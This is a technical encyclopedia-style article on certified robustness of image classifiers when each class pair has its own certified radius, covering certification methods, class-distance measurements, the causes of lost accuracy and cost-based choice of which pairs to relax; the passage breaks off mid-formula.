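# Certified robustness with different radii for different class pairs

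## What a certified radius is, and what changes when each class pair has its own

Certified robustness is an area of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose answers come with a proof of stability. A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as labeling a photograph "cat" or "truck". The proof shows that no change to the photograph below a certain size limit can alter the answer. Normally the same limit applies to every pair of classes. But cats look much more like dogs than like trucks, so a limit that is easy to guarantee between cats and trucks may be very hard to guarantee between cats and dogs. Two classes that a model often mistakes for each other, with or without an attacker, form a confusable pair. One remedy is to require a smaller limit for that pair and keep the full limit for all others.

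### Perturbations and how to measure them

Research on such proofs grew out of a weakness in neural networks that two groups reported independently in 2013. An attacker can compute a change to an image that is too faint for a person to notice but makes the network return a different class. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this an evasion attack and the altered image an adversarial example. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong class the network returns, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

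Attacking a network cannot show that it is safe. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight. A standard attack, run for 200 steps from ten random starting points, failed to change the network's label. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the permitted size that made the network label the eight as a two.

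Proving that a classifier is robust to small changes in its input requires a definition of "small". A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A perturbation adds something to each number. Its L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change, and its L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All inputs within a distance ε of the original form a norm ball. If each input had only two numbers, the L-infinity ball would be a square and the L2 ball a circle.

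Software usually divides colour values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why the common radius 8/255 is written as a fraction. This radius allows every colour value of every pixel to change at the same time, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps in either direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) writes it as ε = 8. It is the usual setting for CIFAR-10, although *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises it as unrealistically large because even simple detectors spot the altered images almost every time.

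*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an L2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, or a thousand pixels by 8 each. L2 and L-infinity radii are not interchangeable. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture move by 8/255, the change has an L-infinity length of 8/255 but an L2 length of about 1.74.

Neither norm captures what people see as similar. Zhang and Evans (2018) acknowledge this in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* and note that small geometric transformations can also fool a network. A certificate gives no guarantee against such a transformation if it moves the input outside the ball.

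### From class scores to a certificate

A network computes a score for each class and labels the input with the highest-scoring class. The margin of one class over another is the first class's score minus the second's at a given input. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 5.0 for cat, 4.2 for dog and 0.5 for truck. The margin of cat is then 0.8 over dog and 4.5 over truck. An attacker who wants the label "dog" must at least push the margin of cat over dog below zero.

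Li, Xie and Li (2020) use this to define verification in *SoK*, a survey of the field. For each wrong class, verification finds the smallest margin of the right class over it anywhere in the ball. If that margin is positive for every wrong class, the label cannot change. The ordinary certificate therefore already consists of separate checks, one per wrong class, that all use the same radius, though this is not mathematically necessary.

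A certified radius is a distance within which a proof shows that no change to the input produces a forbidden label. Ordinarily, every label but the current one is forbidden. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) distinguishes two properties of such a radius. It is sound if no perturbation within it changes the label, and complete if some perturbation just beyond it does. Soundness makes the radius a guarantee. Completeness usually takes too much computation, because exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, meaning that the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Practical methods therefore compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. This makes the certified radius shorter than the true distance to the nearest change of label, so an input without a certificate may still be safe.

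A reported radius can also be too large, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round. Jin and colleagues exploited this rounding to find adversarial examples inside radii that software had reported as certified.

A certificate also says nothing about whether the label is right. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, put it, it establishes that a prediction is stable, and a network can be stably wrong. The usual figures of merit on a test set therefore ask for both:

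- Clean error is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
- Verified error is the share for which no proof shows a correct answer throughout the required radius.
- Certified accuracy is one minus verified error.

The worst error an attacker could cause lies between the clean and verified error. It is hard to tell exactly where, because verified error depends on the prover as well as the network. For instance, Gowal and colleagues counted an image as attackable when their solver timed out.

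*Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* (Wang, Eykholt and colleagues, 2020) reports that a small network trained for certification on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 had a clean error of 57.10% and a verified error of 69.92%. The same network had a clean error of about 22% after ordinary training. Unequal radii are an attempt to recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Three ways to obtain a certificate

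Methods of certification fall into three broad families, a division that *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) also follows.

The first family propagates bounds through the network. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with an interval from its value minus ε to its value plus ε. Each layer then turns the incoming intervals into outgoing ones. For example, suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The midpoint of the output is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. The half-widths add even when a weight is negative, which gives 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, the method compares the lowest possible score of the right class with the highest possible score of each other class. This takes about as much computation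 as running the network twice. The intervals get very wide in an ordinary network, but Gowal and colleagues found that a network can be trained to keep them narrow. More elaborate versions track linear relations between neurons, which gives sharper bounds but takes more computation.

A second method limits how steep the network can be. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. A network is a chain of layers, so the product of the layers' constants is a valid constant for the whole network. For the L2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as the margin over the runner-up divided by √2 times L. With L = 1, the cat picture above gets a radius of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The dog is the runner-up and sets this radius; against the truck alone, it would be about 3.2. Computing the radius takes only one run of the network.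 The product of layer constants is much too large in ordinary networks, so designers build or train the layers to keep it small, and *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to models with a billion parameters. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) add an extra output that scores highest whenever the margin is too small for the chosen radius, so the network abstains where it has no certificate.

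Randomized smoothing, the third family, treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent label. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top label has probability p under the noise and the runner-up has probability q, the majority label cannot change within the L2 radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Because p and q cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, they are estimated from samples, and the guarantee holds only with high probability, typically 99.9%. *LipNeXt* criticizes the method for this uncertainty and for needing thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote,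 not to the underlying network.

### The radius table

Now let each pair of classes have its own radius. Write εᵢⱼ for the distance within which an input of class i must not receive the label j. The table of all these numbers is the radius table, and a classifier F satisfies it at an input x of class i if, for every other class j,

F(x′) ≠ j for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ εᵢⱼ.

Rows stand for the class of the input and columns for the forbidden label. The diagonal stays empty, and εᵢⱼ need not equal εⱼᵢ. Each entry is a guarantee against one kind of targeted attack. Here is a table for four classes, in the L-infinity norm:

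| Class of the input | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "car" | Label "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | – | 2/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| dog | 2/255 | – | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| car | 8/255 | 8/255 | – | 0 |
| truck | 8/255 | 8/255 | 2/255 | – |

The entry for cat and truck guarantees that if every colour value in a picture of a cat changes by at most 8 steps out of 255, the classifier will not call the result a truck. The entry for cat and dog guarantees that the classifier will not call the result a dog if each value changes by at most 2 steps. An attacker who uses 5 steps may therefore turn the cat into a dog, but not into a car or a truck. Up to 2 steps the answer is "cat", and from there up to 8 steps it is "cat" or "dog". The smallest entry in a row is the distance within which the label cannot change at all, so relaxing a single pair (requiring a smaller radius for it) means the label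 may change beyond that smaller radius, however large the other entries in the row are.

The ordinary certificate, with its uniform radius, is the special case in which every entry in the table equals the same ε. Another special case has only two values. The designer sorts the classes into groups, then sets a large radius for labels in different groups (the inter-group or between-group radius) and a small one for labels in the same group (the intra-group or within-group radius). Apart from its zero, the table above has this form, with the animals in one group and the vehicles in the other.

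The zero marks an ignored pair. The classifier must not mistake the unperturbed car for a truck, but it may make that mistake on any neighbouring picture. One can also leave the pair out of the test, so that even a mistake on the original picture does not count. Zhang and Evans define robust error this way and report clean error separately. A zero and a missing entry are easy to confuse when comparing results.

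On a test set, the picture's known class determines the row. In use, nobody knows the class, so the predicted label has to select the row. The guarantee is then only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

The definition of verified error still applies, with an input counted as verified if a proof covers every entry in its row. Lowering an entry can never raise the verified error of a given network, because every earlier proof still holds. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves the matching result for radii under smoothing. At a correctly classified input, the radius against one harmful label is at least as large as the radius against a set of harmful labels that includes it, which is at least as large as the ordinary radius. Part of any improvement therefore comes from the easier requirement and not from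 the network. Clean error, by contrast, does not depend on the radii in the table, so it falls only if training for the looser guarantee has produced a better network.

"Looser" here means a smaller radius, and so a weaker guarantee, whereas in the verification literature a "loose bound" is one far from the true value. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) uses "non-uniform" for budgets that differ between input features, so that one pixel may change more than another. Such budgets stretch the ball in some directions but treat all wrong labels alike, while a radius table keeps the ball's shape and varies its size with the label to be excluded.

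Four works developed this idea. In 2018 Zhang and Evans kept a single radius but assigned a cost to each change of class, so that training and certification could ignore harmless changes. In 2020 Wang and colleagues varied the radius itself, using a large one between dissimilar groups of classes and a small one, or none, within each group. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) let the designer specify affinity sets, which are sets of labels that the model need not separate. It certified that a set of top-scoring labels stays the same under attack and lies within one affinity set. Xin and colleagues, in work first posted in 2023 and published in 2025, added costs to randomized smoothing and defined certified radii against a single label and against a chosen set of labels. This made such guarantees practical for large networks and medical images.

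## Finding out whether confusable classes limit a uniform radius

Wang and colleagues attribute the high error of certified networks to the similarity of some classes. In their account, cats and dogs lie so close together that a large radius around one overlaps the radius around the other. If they are right, using a smaller radius for such pairs removes a requirement that no classifier could meet. Otherwise, it gives up protection that a better method could have provided.

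### The overlap argument

Two inputs x and z from different classes cannot both be certified at radius r if the distance d between them is less than 2r. The point halfway between them is d/2 from each, so it lies inside both balls of radius r. The certificate for x requires the classifier to give that point x's label, and the certificate for z requires z's label, but a classifier returns only one label per input. This limit applies to any network, however it is trained.

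Suppose each input is a single number, with one cat at 0, one dog at 1 and one car at 6. With a uniform radius of 1, the label must be "cat" from −1 to 1, "dog" from 0 to 2 and "car" from 5 to 7. The cat and dog requirements conflict between 0 and 1, so at most one of those two inputs can be verified, and the lowest possible verified error is one in three. The largest uniform radius that works for all three inputs is just under 0.5, half the distance from cat to dog. This limit also applies to the car, although its nearest neighbour is 5 away.

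Now suppose we require a radius of only 0.4 between cat and dog, in both directions, and keep 1 for every pair that involves the car. A classifier can return "cat" below 0.5, "dog" from 0.5 to 3.5 and "car" above 3.5. The cat and the dog are then each 0.5 away from the other's label, and every label change that involves the car is at least 2.5 away. Every radius in the table holds, so verified error falls to zero.

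Overlap forces errors on unperturbed inputs only when the two inputs are at most the radius r apart. When they are between r and 2r apart, it raises only verified error. At radius 1, the dog lies within the cat's ball, so certifying the cat forces the label "cat" on the dog. At radius 0.7, the balls still overlap from 0.3 to 0.7, so the two animals cannot both be certified, but both can be labeled correctly.

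### Where certified networks make their mistakes

The evidence for the argument is mostly which classes get confused in a small CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues trained for a radius of 8/255. The network labels a dog as a cat 33.53% of the time and as a car only 7.48% of the time. Its clean error is 57.10%, of which 13.77 percentage points are confusions between animals and vehicles. About three quarters of its mistakes are therefore between two animals or two vehicles, compared with fewer than half if wrong labels were random.

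Zhang and Evans found a similar pattern in robustness proofs. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for a uniform L-infinity radius of 0.2. For each pair of digits, they then counted how many images of one digit lacked a proof against being labelled as the other. Only 0.26% of the 1s lacked a proof against "9", but about 10% of the 9s lacked one against "4". On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255, 19.90% of frogs lacked a proof against "bird", and 9.30% of cats lacked one against "plane".

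Such a pattern is weak evidence, because an ordinary network also confuses cats with dogs more often than with trucks. The overlap argument makes a sharper prediction, which is that a larger radius should add mistakes mainly between similar classes. Wang and colleagues trained the same small network for 2/255 and for 8/255, and their figures allow a rough check:

| Clean error on CIFAR-10 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 | Increase |
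|---|---|---|---|
| Between animals and vehicles | 8.62% | 13.77% | by 60% |
| Within either group (by subtraction) | 35.63% | 43.33% | by 22% |
| Total | 44.25% | 57.10% | by 29% |

The within-group errors rose by more percentage points, but the between-group errors grew more in proportion. In a much larger network from the same experiments, the between-group errors doubled while the within-group errors grew by 38%. Crowding among similar classes should not make a network mistake more animals for vehicles. The figures look more like a general decline in accuracy, which adds the most errors between classes that were already hard to tell apart.

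### Three possible causes

At least three mechanisms could produce errors that gather in confusable pairs. The images may really lie too close together, as the overlap argument supposes. The true label may change inside the ball, so that a correct classifier would have to change its answer too. Or the images may be far enough apart, while loose bounds or weak training keep the network from exploiting the room between them. Each mechanism predicts something different:

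| Cause | Distance between differently labelled images | Effect of better proofs and training | Effect of a smaller radius for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overlap | Less than twice the radius | None beyond a fixed limit | Ends the conflict once the radius is under half the distance |
| Label change inside the ball | May be large, since the dataset need not contain the ambiguous images | Certifies more answers that people would call wrong | Makes the guarantee correct |
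| Loose bounds or weak training | More than twice the radius | Recovers the loss | Helps, but gives up an attainable guarantee |

### Measured distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart differently labelled images are. For every training image in four datasets they searched for the nearest training image with another label. Half the smallest distance is the largest uniform radius at which no two balls overlap. All the figures below are in the L-infinity norm, on the scale from 0 to 1:

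| Dataset | Usual radius in experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure excludes three faulty images out of 73,257. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and very noisy images. The distances from test images to training images of another class are slightly larger in every row.

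For CIFAR-10, half the distance is about 27/255, more than three times the radius at which Wang and colleagues lost so much accuracy. The full distance is the smallest between any two differently labelled training images, so cats and dogs are at least that far apart. For MNIST, balls of radius 0.2 overlap only if the images are less than 0.4 apart, and no two differently labelled training digits are closer than 0.737. Overlapping balls therefore cannot explain why a tenth of the 9s lacked a proof against "4".

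Yang and colleagues also proved that a perfect classifier exists when different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier gives each input the label of the class whose nearest member is closest. An image from the data is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other class. Moving the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r. Its own class is then still closer than r and every other class still farther than r, so the label stays the same.

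Another calculation, which uses the L2 norm, also measures how much error the overlaps cause. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) draw a graph that links two or more images, each from a different class, if their balls all share a common point. The classifier may randomize its answers, so each image has some probability of being classified correctly under the worst attack. The probabilities for the images in any link can add up to at most 1. A linear program finds the highest possible average probability, and subtracting this from 1 gives the optimal loss, the lowest that any classifier can achieve on those images. In the example on the line, the cat and the dog share a link and the car has none, so the optimal loss is one third.

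On the CIFAR-10 training set, the optimal loss is zero at L2 radii of 1.0 and 2.0. The best certified models on a public leaderboard had losses of 0.6 and 0.8 at these radii. An L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 extends at most 1.74 from its center in L2 distance, so it fits inside an L2 ball of radius 2.0. Since the L2 balls do not conflict, the optimal loss is also zero for the L-infinity balls.

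Neither result shows that anyone can learn such a classifier. Both concern a finite set of images, and Yang and colleagues concede that closer pairs may exist outside these sets, though too rarely to appear in the test sets. A classifier also has to label images it has never seen. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can lie nearer to a member of another class than to the other members of its own. The nearest-class rule then mislabels a new image even though no balls overlap. Separation therefore shows that a large uniform radius is possible on the given images, but gives little indication of how hard it is to reach on new ones.

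Exact duplicates with different labels are the only case that no radius can fix. Even setting the entry in the radius table to zero fails, because the same image would need two labels. *OCCAM* (2024) reports no such duplicates in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 images of CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes), and 8 among 40,000 images of ImageNet, which is too few to affect the results noticeably.

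### A claimed limit on certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, conclude much more pessimistically that Bayes error limits certified accuracy. Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier when the same input can belong to more than one class. For example, if a photograph could show either a cat or the back of a dog, no classifier can label every such photograph correctly. Zhang and Sun argue that certified training makes this worse because it requires one label throughout the ball around each input. This in effect spreads the probability of each class over the width of the ball, so the classes overlap at least as much as before. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, they calculate that no classifier can exceed a certified accuracy of 67.49%. The network they trained reached 60.12%.

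This seems to contradict the measured distances, since the CIFAR-10 training images still do not conflict at four times that radius. The difference comes from how Zhang and Sun obtain the density of each class. They first tested the calculation on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, where an exact formula gives the densities. The limit there was 85.72% and a certified network achieved 84.24%, so the theory seems to work when the distribution is known. No such formula exists for photographs, so they used kernel density estimation, which places a small hill of probability around every sample image and adds up the hills. With a few thousand images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the chosen width of the hills largely determines how much cats and dogs overlap. The 67.49% is therefore a limit for the estimated distribution, not for the benchmark images themselves.

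In reply to the separation result, Zhang and Sun argue that real labels are less certain than a dataset suggests. When people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, they disagreed on more than a third of them. That is a good reason to expect some unavoidable error, especially between cats and dogs. But this ambiguity already exists at radius zero, and it is small. Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error there at no more than 5.2%, compared with an unavoidable loss of about 32.5% once they smear the data distribution over the ball. Nearly all of the claimed limit therefore depends on the smearing, and so on the estimated density between the images.

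The limit also depends on requiring that no perturbation cause a misclassification. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) finds that if a small share of the perturbations in a ball may cause one, the error is bounded below only by the Bayes error for a much smaller ball. This is an alternative to relaxing the requirement for some class pairs, but it is unattractive against an attacker, who will look for the perturbations that cause misclassifications.

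### When the true label changes inside the ball

Even when a dataset is well separated, the ball around an image can include pictures that people would assign to another class, because the dataset does not contain every recognisable image. For example, a picture halfway between a 3 and a 5 may look like a 5 to everyone but be missing from the dataset. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for such pictures in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Given an image of a digit, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original towards it within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with ordinary digits. An alteration counted as a success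 if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| L-infinity radius on MNIST | Program changed the human label | Hand editing changed the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested the altered digits on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. The network agreed with the people on 63% of the pictures made by the program and 12% of those made by hand. The proof was correct, and the network kept its label throughout the ball as certified, even where the digit had changed into another one.

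For such images, a large certified radius is a defect because it guarantees the wrong answer, and a smaller radius corrects this. But these label changes cannot explain a high error on the benchmark, because the test set does not contain the altered pictures. A network can therefore reach 87% even with a radius that is plainly too large.

For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Both are well above 8/255, though a better search might find smaller changes that work. On ImageNet, a pattern of strength 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. The new class therefore need not seem similar in meaning to the original, and a list of confusable animals would miss such a pair.

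They also prove that a distance that always agreed with human judgement would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. So no table of radii can follow the true boundary exactly. Using different radii for different class pairs can come closer than using a uniform radius, but some images will always be nearer to the boundary than the rest of their class.

### Loose bounds and weak training

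Wang and colleagues specify that the overlap is between "estimations" of the robustness regions. The ball around an image is known exactly, but the scores that the network can produce inside the ball must be estimated. Interval bounds enclose those scores in a box that is usually too large, so the boxes for a cat and a dog may overlap even if the true sets of scores are well apart.

A tiny network shows why loose bounds make proofs fail first for confusable pairs. Suppose the input is a single number near 0.5, and two neurons u and v both copy it. The margin of cat over dog is u − v + 0.1, and the margin over truck is u − v + 1. Since u and v are always equal, the true margins are 0.1 and 1, and the label can never change. Interval bounds don't take this equality into account. At a radius of 0.1 around 0.5, each neuron lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the bounds on u − v are −0.2 and 0.2. The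 lower bound on the margin over dog is then −0.1, and the proof fails. The lower bound on the margin over truck is 0.8, and the proof succeeds. At a radius of 0.04, both proofs succeed. The bounds are equally loose for both pairs, but only the pair with the small margin loses its certificate at the larger radius. A per-pair table of verified error would look the same as if the classes really overlapped, and a smaller radius would seem to fix the problem.

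Given the large distances in CIFAR-10, this is the most plausible explanation for the lost accuracy. Training results also support it. Adversarial training teaches a network on attacked images without trying to prove that the network is robust. When Yang and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, practically the same as 8/255, clean error rose from 6.19% to 16.49%, about 10 percentage points. Training for a certificate at that radius added about 35 points in the small network of Wang and colleagues. The networks differ, but size alone does not explain the gap, because a network with about fifty times as many parameters did no better under certified training, at 57.48%. If crowded classes forced the errors, adversarial training would show a similar increase.

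Adversarial training generalises poorly, which also suggests that overlap between classes is not the limit. Under attack, the network of Yang and colleagues was right on about 93% of the training images but only 43.51% of the test images, so it had enough capacity to fit the training data at this radius. With TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in output inside the ball, combined with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, test accuracy under attack rose to 52.32% and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank to about 26 points. These accuracies were measured with an attack that may miss some errors, so they are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

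Zhang and Evans showed that changing which mistakes training penalises can strengthen a weak pair. In their uniformly trained MNIST network, 10.08% of the 4s lacked a proof against "9". When they retrained at the same radius of 0.2 but penalised only this mistake, the share fell to 1.02% and clean error fell from 3.39% to 3.00%. The two classes may still conflict, because the boundary may have moved towards the 9s and left more of them without a proof against "4". When they protected the ten most vulnerable pairs together, verified error for these pairs fell only from 11.14% to 7.02%, so some competition between pairs remains. The distances in MNIST show that this competition arises in the network and its bounds, not in the digits.

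Progress at a uniform radius is another test, because the CIFAR-10 images have stayed the same while the methods improved. Zhang and Sun report that the best certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Certified accuracy counts only correctly labeled images, so the 2023 model's clean error was at most 37.16%. The small network of Wang and colleagues had a clean error of 44.25% when trained for that radius and 21.63% after ordinary training. The 2023 model therefore recovered at least 7 of the 22.6 points of clean accuracy lost by the small network, without relaxing the radius for any class pair. Much of this gain may be due to network size, since the larger network of Wang and colleagues already had a clean error of 38.03% in 2020.

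Results at 8/255 are worse, and Zhang and Sun (2024) still put the drop in accuracy at up to 60%. Research on uniform radii continues. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) improves certificates from randomized smoothing with a penalty that makes a network's weights less alike. A pair of classes that needs a smaller radius with one training method may therefore not need it with a later one.

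### How to tell the causes apart

The first step is to find each image's nearest neighbour in every other class, using the same norm as the planned certificate. This does not require a network. If half the smallest distance between two classes is larger than the planned radius, balls of that radius around their images do not overlap in the available data. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses half the smallest distance between classes in the whole dataset as the radius for testing classifiers against corrupted inputs. Computing this value separately for each pair shows which classes are closest together.

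One mislabeled image can determine the smallest distance, so it helps to count the conflicts too. One can pair conflicting images from the two classes, using each image at most once. The largest possible number of pairs equals the minimum number of images that any classifier must leave without a certificate at that radius. If there are 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs but at most three such pairs, overlap rules out only three of 2,000 certificates, so a verified error of 40% between the two classes has another cause.

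Checking for label changes requires human judges. The tester moves every pixel of an image towards an image of the other class by at most the planned radius, then shows the result to people who have not seen the original. If they often choose the other class, the radius is too large for this pair, whatever the verifier reports. If they do not, the radius is less likely to be too large, but it may still be. Hand editing at 0.4 succeeded more than twice as often as the program of Tramèr and colleagues, so an automatic search alone can make a radius look safer than it is.

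The next step is to build the per-pair table of verified error and a matching table of how often a targeted attack succeeds on the same network. Suppose 40% of the cat images lack a proof against "dog", but an attack makes the network classify only 12% as dogs. The other 28% are undecided. The next check is to run a tighter verifier on these, for instance one that tracks linear relations between neurons, or an exhaustive search with a time limit. If it proves most of them safe, the original bounds were loose and the pair can keep its radius. If it finds successful attacks instead, the network is vulnerable, and if the cat and dog images are also far apart, the training is at fault. In that case, low verified error on the training images but high verified error on the test images suggests that the network needs more data or stronger regularisation. If verified error is already high on the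 training images, the method cannot fit the requirement.

A tighter verifier cannot reduce clean error, which depends only on the network. One can find the source of these errors by training the same architecture normally, against attacks at the planned radius, and for a certificate at that radius, then comparing how often each version mistakes an unperturbed cat for a dog. If the rate is already high after normal training, the classes are hard to tell apart at any radius, and a smaller one will not help much. If the rate jumps only in the certified version, the extra errors come from the certification method. A smaller radius for cats and dogs may still be the best available choice, but the full radius is worth trying again whenever a better method appears.

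## Deciding by harm and meaning which class pairs may be relaxed

A confusable pair is a candidate for a smaller radius, but whether the smaller radius is safe depends on the consequences of confusing the two classes. Wang and colleagues largely equate similarity with low harm, since they expect that in safety-critical tasks, confusing similar classes usually does less harm than confusing dissimilar ones. In their example, a self-driving car that reads a speed limit of 40 as 30 only changes its speed, while one that reads a speed limit as a stop sign comes to a sudden halt. If this were always true, a measure of similarity would be enough to choose which pairs to relax.

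It does not hold everywhere, because a pair can be hard or easy to tell apart and, separately, harmless or harmful to confuse:

| | Confusion does little harm | Confusion does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | Pine and oak: relax | Benign and malignant skin lesions: keep the radius |
| Easy to tell apart | Car and bus: may be relaxed, but there is little to gain | Pedestrian and car: keep the radius |

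The tree and road-user examples come from *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021). In the skin lesion example, similarity is misleading. A mole and an early melanoma can look almost the same in a photograph, so a method that groups classes by appearance may put them together and relax the pair that the classifier exists to separate. Zhang and Evans describe mistaking a rare cancerous lesion for a benign one as an extremely serious error. If no network reaches the planned radius for this pair, reducing the radius would improve the reported figures without making the patient any safer. The designer can instead look for a better training method or let the classifier abstain and refer the patient to a doctor.

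Confusing two speed limits is harmless only for the limits that Wang and colleagues chose. The signs for 30 and 80 differ in one digit, and a 3 looks much like an 8. A car that reads 30 as 80 may speed past a school, while one that reads 80 as 30 brakes hard on a fast road, much like a car stopping for an imaginary stop sign. The harm depends on how far apart the two limits are and on which one the car mistakes for the other.

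### Cost matrices

A cost matrix can record both harm and meaning. It is laid out like a radius table, but its entries measure harm instead of distance. In Zhang and Evans's binary version, an entry is 1 if the change matters and 0 if it does not. The labels marked 1 in a class's row form that class's target set. An input counts as certified if a proof rules out every label in its class's target set within the radius, even if other labels remain possible. Classes whose rows contain only zeros are left out of the count.

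For instance, suppose only changes from an animal to a vehicle matter on CIFAR-10. The six animal rows then have four ones each and the four vehicle rows have none, so the error is measured over only the 6,000 animal pictures in the test set. With a network that Zhang and Evans trained for a uniform radius of 2/255, 16.67% of the animal pictures lacked a full proof against the vehicle labels. In the opposite direction, 12.07% of the vehicle pictures lacked a full proof against the animal labels.

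Real-valued entries in a cost matrix can also express degrees of harm. Zhang and Evans consider a cheque forger, who gains by changing a digit to a larger one. They set the cost of changing digit i into digit j to (i − j)² if j is larger, and to zero otherwise, so turning a 1 into a 9 costs 64 and turning it into a 2 costs 1. They score a network by adding up the costs of all labels that the proof fails to exclude for each image, then averaging over the images. A network trained for a uniform radius had an average cost of 2.245. Training with the cost matrix reduced this to 0.947 and raised clean error only slightly, from 3.39% to 3.47%.

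This score can exceed the harm an attacker could do. If an image of a 2 lacks a proof against both 3 and 7, its cost is 1 + 25 = 26, but an attacker can produce only one label at a time and so do at most 25 worth of damage. Anyone who relies on the certificate also needs to know which changes remain possible, and an average cost doesn't show this. In a test on CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans made a change from a vehicle to an animal ten times as costly as one from a vehicle to another vehicle. The average cost fell from 4.183 to 3.095 and clean error from 31.80% to 26.19%. But an average cost of about 3 could mean that nearly every vehicle lacks a proof against all three other vehicles, or that three in ten lack a proof against one animal.

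Zhang and Evans used their costs as illustrations, and they acknowledge that neither dataset has an obvious cost matrix with a real security meaning. Their results show that training can follow a given matrix, but they do not establish how to choose a sensible one. A cost also does not translate directly into a radius, because making a mistake ten times as harmful does not let the attacker change the pixels ten times as much.

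### Threats in one direction

Sometimes the attacker's motive determines which direction of misclassification needs a certificate. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) considers two-class classifiers in which only one class needs protection, so the radius table has a single entry. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail and gains nothing from the reverse. The same holds for malware and fraudulent insurance claims.

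A classifier that labels everything as spam satisfies such an entry but is useless. No perturbation can make it label spam as legitimate, so the certified radius is infinite, but it also blocks all legitimate mail. A one-way guarantee therefore means little without the clean accuracy on the other class. Pfrommer and colleagues compare methods at the decision threshold where both classes have the same clean accuracy.

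Their networks are built for certification in one direction. The network computes a score g that is positive for the protected class, and g is a convex function, which means that its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes. The slope at the input therefore limits how fast the score can fall, however far the attacker moves. This gives the radius

r = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖\*,

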